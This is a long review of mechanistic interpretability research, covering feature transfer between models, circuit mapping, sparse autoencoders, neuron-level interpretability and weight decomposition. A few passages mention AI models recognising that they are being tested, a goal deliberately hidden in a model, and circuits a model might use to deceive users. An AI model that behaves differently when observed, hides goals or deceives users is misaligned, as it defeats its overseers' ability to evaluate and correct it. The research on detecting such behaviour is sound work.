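Two models may learn the same features but represent them in different directions. A sparse autoencoder trained on one model would then misread the other. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) tested this on nine versions of Pythia-70M trained with different random seeds. McCann scored reconstructions by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction of the activations and 0 for one no better than always guessing their average. From the middle layers onwards, an autoencoder trained on one version scored below 0 on the others. After McCann applied the rotation that best aligned the two versions' activations, the same autoencoder scored 0.85 to 0.99.

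The same thing happened between stages of one training run. A dictionary trained on an early checkpoint scored −0.86 on the final model and 0.73 after a rotation.

McCann concludes that the seeds compute the same function in rotated coordinates, but other results in the paper suggest a weaker conclusion. In a small network trained on brackets, the dictionary also scored 0.94 to 0.98 on random noise with the same average and correlations as real activations, so a high score doesn't prove that the features match. A stricter test is whether each feature is active on the same tokens in both seeds. In Pythia-70M, rotation raised the average correlation from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44, which means that much of what individual features respond to still didn't carry over.

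A rotation can't connect models of different sizes, because their activation vectors have different lengths. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, instead learned a "stitch", which multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant:

activation in model B ≈ (activation in model A × P) + b

To test a stitch, they ran the early layers of a small model, translated the output and fed it into the later layers of a larger one. They measured loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Stitching GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium gave a loss of 3.08, compared with 3.07 for GPT-2 small alone and 2.77 for GPT-2 medium alone, so the combination worked but did no better than the smaller model. Stitching Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B gave 3.28, worse than either model alone.

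Chen and colleagues also translated steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change what it does. Their vectors made Gemma answer in another language. After translation from the 2B model to the 9B model, the vectors worked about as well as the 9B model's own vectors for some languages and hardly at all for others. In every pair of models in the study, both models came from the same family.

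### Larger models and other families

Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters identify indirect objects in broadly the same way. But the circuits in the larger models included duplicate token heads, which the circuit in the smallest model lacked. Circuits also tended to have more parts in larger models, with a correlation between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9 across four tasks.

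The difference between model families was larger. Pythia has heads like GPT-2 small's negative name movers, but they lower the score of the wrong name and so help with the task. Tigges and colleagues warn that they studied only one family and only tasks that small models can do. Harder tasks may allow more algorithms, so models might differ more on them.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) introduced a way to check whether two models share an explanation without stating it. The method makes variants of each model by changing parts outside its circuit for the task, which shouldn't affect how it does the task, and then compares activations. If the models work differently, each model's activations should be closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other model's variants. If they work the same way, neither set of variants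 should be consistently closer. The resulting score, congruity, runs from 0 for models that are easy to tell apart to 1 for models that are indistinguishable.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks with known algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two looked for duplicates by counting. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting and counting ones.

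Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on identifying indirect objects. Average congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, which had found one circuit in GPT-2 small and medium and a different one across Pythia. Sun and Toneva argue that, for this task, an explanation of Pythia-160M would also apply to Pythia-2.8B, a model about 17 times larger.

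The method still requires researchers to find circuits, because they must know which parts of each model they can safely change. Sun and Toneva took this information from the earlier studies. They couldn't explain why two of the Pythia models were unusually similar to particular GPT-2 models.

### Mapping a small model's circuit onto a larger one

If models in a family work in similar ways, a circuit from a small model might show researchers where to look in a larger one. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, trained a mapping to do this:

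1. Score every attention head and MLP in the small model by how much it matters for a task. Call this list of scores s.
2. Multiply s by a table of learned weights, W, to predict a score for every head and MLP in the larger model.
3. Convert each predicted score into a number m between 0 and 1.
4. Run the larger model, but replace each part's activation with a mixture: m × its normal activation + (1 − m) × its activation on an altered prompt. If m is 0.9, the part keeps most of its normal activation.
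5. Adjust W to make the following total as small as possible:

change in the model's predictions + λ × average m

The constant λ sets how strongly training favours small circuits. Without this penalty, W could simply keep every part of the larger model.

Shao and colleagues used the tasks from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. They counted the two sets of science questions separately and split arithmetic into addition and subtraction. Their main model families were Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5. They used the benchmark's CPR score, which is higher when circuits do the task well. An untrained W scored 0.25.

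They compared the mapped circuits with those from a direct search, which scores the larger model's own parts. The table shows the results for mapping from the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3 model to the 3-billion one. For each task, they trained W only on the other five tasks.

| Task | Direct search | Mapped circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Multiple choice | 0.47 | 0.48 |
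| Addition | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Subtraction | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Science questions, easy | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Science questions, hard | 0.48 | 0.38 |

On average, the mapped circuits scored higher than those found by direct search, 0.44 against 0.38. But this advantage comes from arithmetic, where the direct search did no better than an untrained mapping. On the other four tasks, the direct search scored slightly higher, 0.44 against 0.41. Shao and colleagues suggest that attribution gives cleaner scores in smaller models, which would explain how a mapped circuit could outperform a direct one.

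The mapping did much worse where the direct search worked well. On multiple-choice questions in the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, the direct search scored 1.02 and the best circuit mapped from the 1-billion model scored 0.51. From the smallest Qwen-2.5 model to the next size up, the mapping scored 0.30, compared with 1.07 for the direct search. Shao and colleagues describe this as recovering 28% of the direct score, but an untrained mapping scored 0.25, which is 23% by the same calculation. Training closed only about 6% of the gap between the untrained score and the direct score.

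A failed mapping doesn't show that two models work differently. On the indirect-object task, mapping from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium scored no better than an untrained W, while the direct search scored 1.42, even though earlier researchers had found that these two models use the same circuit. The mapping works only with importance scores for whole heads and MLPs, and Shao and colleagues say that noise in these scores may limit it.

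When the mapping succeeded, it was using information from the small model, because shuffling the small model's scores usually brought the result down close to 0.25. Matching layers by relative depth, with no training, scored 0.25 on all six tasks. This fits Trott's finding that a part's position in one model is a poor guide to its position in another.

### Similar activations, different computations

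Researchers can also compare models without finding any circuits, by measuring how similar their activations are. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, did this for 16 models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used 800 problems on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. Their measure was centred kernel alignment, or CKA:

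CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y hold the two models' activations, with one row for each problem and the averages subtracted. The bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA measures whether problems with similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other. Suppose one model has nearly the same activations for two questions about fractions and very different ones for a question about whales. If the other model shows the same pattern, CKA is high, even if the two models use different directions. The score is 1 when the patterns match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. Rotating the activations doesn't change the score, so CKA ignores the differences between seeds that McCann had to correct.

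Usama and Chang split each model at a decision point, the first layer where a simple classifier could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that findings about how models process their input should carry over between architectures, but findings about later reasoning probably won't.

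The paper's other results weaken this conclusion. Untrained models, with random weights, had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. Models can therefore score highly just because they share a basic design, so the 0.875 is weak evidence that they have learned the same circuits. Another comparison gives a CKA of 0.917 in deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.274 after the decision point. CKA was also higher on problems where two models gave different answers (0.951) than where they gave the same one (0.906).

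The measure also has more general weaknesses. Usama and Chang cite earlier work showing that it can approach its maximum when there are few examples compared with the number of activations. It can also change when researchers transform the activations in ways that leave the model's behaviour the same. A low score therefore doesn't prove that two models use different mechanisms.

CKA also can't show which heads matter. In six of the smaller models, Usama and Chang switched off one attention head at a time on 30 problems that each model had answered correctly. Switching off the most influential head changed 43% to 63% of answers in the four models they list as using multi-head attention, and 20% in each of the two they list as using grouped-query attention. In multi-head attention, each head has its own weights for reading from earlier tokens, while in grouped-query attention, several heads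 share some of these weights. Many newer models use the grouped design, so Usama and Chang argue that findings from older models may not apply to them.

This is weak evidence for a difference between the designs. There were only 30 problems, so 20% is six answers and 63% is 19. Each figure also comes from the single most disruptive head tested. One of the labels seems wrong too. The 63% came from Qwen-2.5-1.5B, which *CircuitKIT* (2026), a paper on software for finding circuits, lists as a grouped-query model. If that listing is right, the highest figure belongs to the design reported to have low figures.

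### Starting again on a new model

An automatic search on a new model can be quick. *CircuitKIT* reports searches on two tasks in six models from different families, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. Each took between 86 and 366 seconds, with no tuning for each family. But the search only finds the parts of a circuit. Someone still has to work out what they do and test the explanation, which took about a day per circuit even in Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models.

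Dictionaries require far more resources. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 400 sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained for its Gemma 2 models, covering every layer of the two smaller models and selected layers of the largest. The work took over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3 and about 20 pebibytes of storage. Google DeepMind (2024) also put the computation at about 15% of that used to train Gemma 2 9B.

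Google DeepMind then trained another set of sparse autoencoders, this time for Gemma 3. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the new set required about 110 petabytes of storage and has over a trillion parameters. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* adds that the team fine-tuned a separate version of each autoencoder for the chat models. Researchers have trained other sets for Llama and Qwen, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) evaluates these alongside the two Gemma sets.

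Starting from a smaller model's dictionary can reduce the computation needed to train one for a larger model. Chen and colleagues translated a dictionary from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M, then trained it further. To explain about 90% of the variance, they needed 30% to 50% less computation than with a random start, including the computation for the stitch. Without further training, the translated dictionary was clearly worse than one trained on the larger model.

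A new dictionary also needs new labels, because feature 500 in one dictionary has no particular connection to feature 500 in another. Where features seem to match, researchers may be able to use the old labels as guesses, but they have to check each one. They also have to repeat the interventions that supported the original explanation, since parts with similar roles can affect the answer differently, as the negative name movers do in GPT-2 and Pythia.

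These experiments all require access to the model's weights, which many companies don't publish for their most capable models. Outsiders therefore can't repeat Anthropic's experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku or test whether a circuit found in an open model exists in that model too. Lieberum and colleagues say they released their dictionaries partly because others find it hard to build on work that uses proprietary models.

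Developers who publish a model's final weights seldom release other seeds or intermediate checkpoints. Trott recommends Pythia and OLMo 2 as exceptions, but points out that developers choose designs for their own research or commercial reasons, not to cover the range of possible models. Shao and colleagues note that most circuit discovery has used models of around 8 billion parameters or fewer, so there is little direct evidence about whether the circuits found recur in much larger models.

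## Surveys of all the parts of a large model

In the studies so far, researchers chose a behaviour and then looked for the parts responsible, so each new behaviour needed a new search. Researchers could instead try to describe every part of a model in advance, then explain a behaviour by looking up the parts that were active. A complete set of descriptions might also reveal behaviours that nobody had thought to ask about.

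Most of these surveys have treated sparse autoencoder features as the parts. In 2026 several teams went back to individual neurons, and another divided a model's weights into parts.

### Sparse autoencoders and loss recovered

To rewrite an activation vector x, a sparse autoencoder first computes how active each dictionary entry is, which gives a list of numbers f, and then uses f to build a reconstruction x̂:

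f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one entry's direction, and b_enc and b_dec are constant offsets. In the basic version, training adjusts all of these to make the following total as small as possible, on average over many tokens:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the numbers in f)

The constant λ sets the balance between reconstructing activations accurately and using few dictionary entries. With λ at zero, the autoencoder could reconstruct activations very well by using thousands of entries at once, but nobody could interpret the result.

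To find out how much the reconstruction preserves, researchers substitute x̂ for x while the model runs and measure the loss. Loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so better predictions give a lower loss. Loss recovered compares three runs:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − loss of intact model)

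Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.0. Replacing the activations at one layer with zeros raises the loss to 12.0, and replacing them with the reconstruction instead raises it to 2.5. Loss recovered is then (12.0 − 2.5) / (12.0 − 2.0) = 9.5 / 10, or 95%.

### The missing 5% as training compute

A score of 95% is less impressive than it looks, because zeros can severely damage a model's performance and even a poor reconstruction may do far better. The same increase in loss also matters more in a good model than in a bad one. Early in training, loss falls quickly as a model learns which words are common and how they usually combine. Later reductions are smaller and take much more computation. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, therefore considers a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 a lot worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0.

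Researchers can allow for this by asking how much training would produce an equally weak model. Suppose the model in the invented example first reached a loss of 2.5 after a tenth of its training. With the reconstruction in place, it predicts text no better than it did then, so the reconstruction has recovered 10% of the pretraining compute, compared with its score of 95% on the earlier scale.

Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of 2024 at a single layer usually made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Studying circuits of features requires inserting autoencoders at several layers, which could make the loss even worse. Leo Gao, who later led the work on weight-sparse transformers, agreed in a reply that compute is the better scale and that comparing with zeros gives misleadingly large numbers.

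In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) give a real example of the difference between the scales. They divided the weights of a small language model into pieces and measured the model's loss while randomly weakening the pieces that weren't supposed to matter. The loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84. Guessing evenly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give a loss of about 10.8, and measured from that baseline, the pieces recovered 98% of the loss. But the model had already reached 2.84 after 27% of its training. The only figure comparable to this 27% that they found for sparse autoencoders was 10%, for a dictionary of 16 million entries at one layer of GPT-4.

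The conversion isn't always easy. Without a record of the model's own training, researchers have to estimate how loss falls with compute, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied to Bushnaq that the right curve is typically quite hard to find. Equal loss also doesn't mean equal ability, because a model with a reconstruction inserted and a half-trained model may fail on different text. Still, a small gap in loss can correspond to most of what the later stages of training added, so researchers could label every entry in a dictionary and leave much of what makes a large model capable unexplained.

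### Dictionaries in practice

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports a significant approximation error that "shows no signs of going away". Some of the team's new designs reduced the error, but the team couldn't tell how much a given reduction mattered or how low the error needed to be.

There is also no single dictionary for a model, because the features in a dictionary depend partly on the size researchers choose and on chance in training. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes the number of features as a "knob" that sets how finely researchers see the model. As they enlarge a dictionary, one broad entry often splits into several narrower ones, which is known as feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that, at the extreme, a dictionary could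 have a separate entry for every example in the training data, memorising the data without finding any general pattern. Even with size held fixed, Paulo and Belrose reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) that dictionaries of about 131,000 entries for the same part of Llama 3 8B, trained from different random starts, shared only about 30% of their features.

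Reconstruction scores were hard to interpret, so the Google DeepMind team learned more from practical tasks, where the results were mostly disappointing. The team had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would cope better with unfamiliar kinds of data, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. When Anthropic wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognising that it was being tested, the best method was a steering vector made from one pair of contrasting prompts.

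The dictionaries did better when researchers didn't know what to look for. They helped reveal that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing, and they helped investigators find a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model. The Google DeepMind team concludes that autoencoders are a powerful tool for discovery, but that researchers with a specific question should build a dataset to answer it. This agrees with the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, where autoencoder features were no better than plain activations for locating a known quantity.

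Even when used for discovery, dictionaries produce a lot to read. Anthropic still used them in 2026. In that year's June *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson say that a short transcript can yield thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. They averaged the activations over each turn of a conversation and trained an autoencoder on the averages. In one conversation, a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary features were mostly about digits and arithmetic, while the new autoencoder's most active feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

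The averages lose detail, however. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to pick the right turn out of ten using only that turn's features, it succeeded 95% of the time with ordinary features and 74% with averaged ones. But when asked which set described a turn more completely, it chose the averaged features 77% of the time.

### Writing and scoring the descriptions

A model can have hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, and a dictionary can have millions of entries, so language models now write most of the descriptions. In a 2023 OpenAI project, one model read passages that activated a neuron and wrote a short description of it. Another model used the description to predict the neuron's activity on each token of new text, and the project scored the description by how well these predictions matched the actual activity. Cammarata, who started the project, said that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable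 by the most generous measure.

Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, also from 2023, used the same kind of score to compare neurons with dictionary features in a one-layer model. The features scored higher, and a human evaluator who didn't know which were which also rated them higher. On the evaluator's scale of 0 to 14, the median neuron got 0, meaning the evaluator couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Results like these helped persuade much of the field to study dictionaries instead of neurons.

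Researchers have since added other tests. The examples here are for an invented neuron described as "mentions of Colorado".

| Test | What the scorer does |
|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the activation on each token, such as a high value on "Denver" |
| Detection | Says whether the neuron will be active in a given passage |
| Synthesis | Writes a new passage that should activate the neuron strongly |
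| Intruder | Picks out the one passage in a group that doesn't activate the neuron |

The intruder test needs no description, because it measures whether the passages have something in common. The detection test can be easy to pass even when the description is too broad. For example, a neuron might respond only to Colorado's weather but be described as "mentions of Colorado". Anyone given that description can separate a passage about Denver's weather from random text. Separating it from a passage about Colorado politics would be a harder test.

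High scores also need to be compared with a baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that sparse autoencoders, and even causal tests, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against specific alternatives and to report how uncertain it is. Their title refers to a brain-scanning study with a similar false result. Researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people, deliberately omitted a standard statistical correction, and found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions shown.

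All four tests concern what activates a part, which may not reveal what the part does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that raises the score of "John" both for a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description based on when the neuron is active doesn't mention "John".

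### Goodfire's case for neurons

In October 2026 Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had given up on neurons too soon. In many current models, a neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and he counts each sign, or pole, separately. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have a single main job, though many of these also respond to a few related things. He estimates that about 7% have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. The 90% is far higher than the 1.7% of 2023, but the two figures come from different models, tools and definitions. His method also counts a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative as two clean poles, although earlier researchers might have called it one confusing neuron.

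Cammarata also disputes superposition, which had been the leading explanation for confusing neurons. In 2019 he and Olah found a circuit in an image model, InceptionV1, in which a car feature seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination of neurons, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

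The last layer of InceptionV1 had been another reason for pessimism, because almost none of its neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with architectural improvements that other researchers had since developed, keeping its size and training data the same. In the new version, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. When he made the network smaller, its neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, instead of combining unrelated ones.

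He explains most of the remaining oddities by what he calls recursive generalization. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think its responses were unrelated.

These findings undermine some famous examples of superposition, but superposition could still occur elsewhere in a network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where much more compression is needed. For example, the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied has 12,288 neurons, which all write to a stream only 768 numbers wide, so their output directions can't all be perpendicular. Linsefors argues that overlap in the neurons as well would cause too much interference, and that correcting the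 errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile.

#### Testing the claim in one large model

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), published in November, presents Goodfire's more detailed evidence. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The MLPs in such a model consist of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

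The first question was how many neurons matter at once. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its strongest activations, roughly the top and bottom 3%.

They then studied what each neuron does by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, rather than relying only on the passages that activate it. They grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

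Finally, Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given only a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In another test, they ablated a neuron and then restored its strong activations as predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that the test could have repaired. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

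The repair result is the most useful of these for explaining behaviour, because it tests whether a description can replace the neuron while the model runs. It resembles the test that Gao said every existing method would fail, but Gao wanted no loss of performance. This test covers only strong activations, and the repair is incomplete.

#### What each neuron adds to the output

Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, reached similar conclusions in the same month by looking at what neurons contribute to a model's output. They estimate that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved a neuron's output to other layers, it kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. Facts were spread over many neurons, so making a model get a fact wrong usually meant changing many of them, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

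Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether neurons are useful without any further training. The neurons they chose generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods, and neurons also helped in audits. Neurons therefore seem competitive with dictionaries on some practical tasks.

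### Objections to the neuron results

Cammarata says that the share of poles with one job varies with how many weak activations he includes and what he counts as one thing. One neuron's strong activations are about the *Titanic*, while its weak ones also cover other voyages and steam engines. Counting only strong activations, he estimates that closer to 97% of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures, though his samples are small. Promoting "John", as the "John" neuron does, could count as one job or two. Cammarata thinks any such number should be only a rough guide.

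The threshold for switching neurons off also matters. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that Goodfire measured sparsity in only one model and left one of its experts untouched, a shared expert that is active on every token. Under Goodfire's rule, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons when this expert is included, compared with 7.8% without it. If researchers rank all the neurons together, the model needs 12% to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%.

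inneratom-ai then applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models. In the four families of ordinary, dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed on each token still rose:

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
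| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

For someone who wants to explain a behaviour, the number matters more than the share, because nobody could hold 286,000 descriptions for each token in mind. A 2.9% rise in loss isn't necessarily small either, since a 4.8% rise in Bushnaq and colleagues' four-layer model was equivalent to losing 73% of the training compute. inneratom-ai hasn't yet tested Cammarata's 90% estimate but plans to.

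*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises another objection by asking which prompts and documents Goodfire's results rest on, because interpretability is most valuable when a model does something unexpected. The post suggests testing the methods on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, strange tokens that make models misbehave, system prompts and attempts to get around safeguards. It also proposes that an explanation should tell us more than we could learn by reading the prompt. Anthropic's researchers met the same problem with attribution graphs, which consisted mostly of error nodes when the prompt was a disguised request for malware.

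It is also unclear how well neurons can explain more complicated behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to trace circuits of neurons and found that neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from autoencoders. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. But this is a narrow task with a one-word answer, and researchers at Transluce, where some of this work took place, have reported that neuron circuits were not enough for complex behaviours. Neurons are also only in the MLPs, so even a perfect survey of them would leave out how attention moves information between tokens.

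### Dividing up the weights

Parameter decomposition covers attention and MLPs with the same method. It breaks up the weights themselves, whereas an autoencoder breaks up the activations that the weights produce. Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece reads its input along one direction, V, and writes the result along another, U. Adding the leftover Δ makes the pieces sum exactly to the original matrix, and training keeps Δ small. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms that overlap.

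The aim is to find pieces such that the model needs only a few of them on any given token. A second network estimates each piece's importance g, from 0 to 1, on each token. Training pushes these values down, but it also checks that the unimportant pieces really are unimportant:

1. Multiply each piece by a number m between g and 1. A piece with g = 1 must stay as it is, while a piece with g = 0 can be at any strength from full to nothing.
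2. Choose the values of m at random, and also search for the values that do the most damage.
3. Run the model with the altered weights and compare its predictions with the originals.
4. Adjust the pieces and the importance estimates to reduce the difference.

The search for damage makes the test much stricter than ordinary ablation. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5. A researcher who ablates everything outside a proposed circuit might remove both, see no change in the score, and conclude that neither matters. This method counts both as important because removing just one changes the score. According to a forum post announcing the work, the need for this search casts some doubt on circuits found by most other methods.

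Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They decomposed only the 28 million parameters outside the tables that convert between tokens and vectors. About 10,000 pieces ended up in use, with an average of 205 needed per token. In the intruder test, the passages that went with each piece were about as coherent as those for transcoder features. Allowing up to eight times as many pieces didn't increase the number in use, whereas transcoder features kept splitting as the dictionaries got larger.

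The method also separated functions that several attention heads share. For example, one pair of pieces in the second layer detects when "it" comes before a verb such as "is". Most pieces of this kind span every head in the layer, so a survey of whole heads would have missed how these functions are divided.

The decomposition still leaves out much of the model. With only the pieces whose estimated importance was above 0.5, the loss rose to 3.02, a level the model had reached after 8% of its training. The decomposition also failed under longer searches for damage. The difference between its predictions and the original model's, on a measure that is 0 when they are identical, was 0.8 after 20 steps of searching and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches wouldn't necessarily be desirable.

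This four-layer model is the largest language model that researchers have decomposed almost entirely in this way. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) reports experiments on much larger models, up to the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3-8B, but decomposes only one weight matrix in each. The announcement of the four-layer work describes parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. One commenter was less optimistic because the method looks for pieces that matter on few tokens, and suggested that the circuits a model uses to deceive its users might be active on much of its output.

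### From labelled parts to a computation

Even if a survey gave every part of a large model an accurate label, researchers would still need to know how the parts affect one another. The obvious way to find out is to read the connections from the weights. The connection between two features is the degree to which the direction one writes lines up with the direction the other reads.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains why this can mislead even with a perfect set of features. Many features share a narrow residual stream, so their directions overlap and unrelated features can be strongly connected. A hypothetical feature for Dutch place names might appear to drive one for Python errors, although no text ever activates both. Such connections, called interference weights, either don't affect the model's behaviour or make it worse.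 In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic had found many connections between features that were never active together across millions of tokens. To study the problem, Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer and scored each connection by how much it affects the output and whether it helps.

Researchers can avoid unused connections by tracing only the parts that are active on one prompt, as attribution graphs do. But Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish explaining such a graph from explaining the computation. The graph records how much each part contributed on that prompt. The computation also includes the rule that determines those contributions, and on another prompt the same parts may contribute different amounts or cancel out.

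Researchers can still have much to work out after labelling a model's parts. For example, Nikankin and colleagues found simple rules for the neurons that Llama-3-8B uses in arithmetic, and these rules explain why 158 is a candidate answer to 226 − 68. But to predict that the model will choose 158 over 168, a researcher also needs to know how strongly each neuron responds to 226 and 68 and how much it adds to each answer's score, and then add up the contributions of hundreds of neurons.

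## Attempts to explain a whole small model

A person can work through the whole computation of a network with only ten weights, for every possible input at once, but can't do this for a network the size of Llama-3-8B. Some researchers who want complete explanations have therefore started with very small networks, where they can also work out what "complete" should mean.

### Modular addition and automatic programs

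In 2023 Nanda and colleagues, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer does modular addition with 113 "hours" instead of 12. The network turns each number into an angle. On an ordinary clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. These add up to 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock. Given a and b, the network scores each possible answer c with a sum of terms of the form

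cos(w(a + b − c))

where w converts numbers into angles. Each term reaches its maximum when c is the right answer. Some wrong answers come close for one value of w, so the network uses several values, and only the right answer does well on all of them. Nanda and colleagues found this method in the weights and activations and confirmed it with ablations.

Zhong and colleagues found their apparent counterexample to universality in the same task. According to a summary from IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics, some of their networks used this "Clock" algorithm, others used a less intuitive one called "Pizza", and others used something more complex.

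In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated the process for some tiny networks. They trained recurrent neural networks, which read their input one item at a time and update a short list of numbers as they go, on 62 algorithmic tasks. Their method converts a trained network into a machine with a finite number of states, then writes that machine as a Python program. It succeeded on 32 of the 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 couldn't solve.

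### Compact proofs

A formula or a program describes the function a network approximates, but not how often the network's output is correct. Gross, Agrawal, Chan and others addressed that question in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) by training a small transformer to report the largest number in a list and writing several proofs that its accuracy was at least a certain amount.

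Suppose the list has four numbers, each from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴ such lists, nearly 17 million, and a brute-force proof runs the network on all of them. This gives the exact accuracy but doesn't explain how the network works. Now suppose a researcher finds that the network attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. In simplified form, a proof can then check that attention favours the larger number in every pair and that the network copies each number correctly. That takes a few thousand checks, so understanding the network makes the proof much shorter.

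The shorter proof also guarantees less, because the network attends slightly to the smaller numbers too, and the proof has to assume that these small effects combine in the worst possible way. In the extreme case, a proof that the network is at least 0% accurate is very short but useless. A better explanation allows a shorter proof of the same guarantee, or a stronger guarantee from a proof of the same length.

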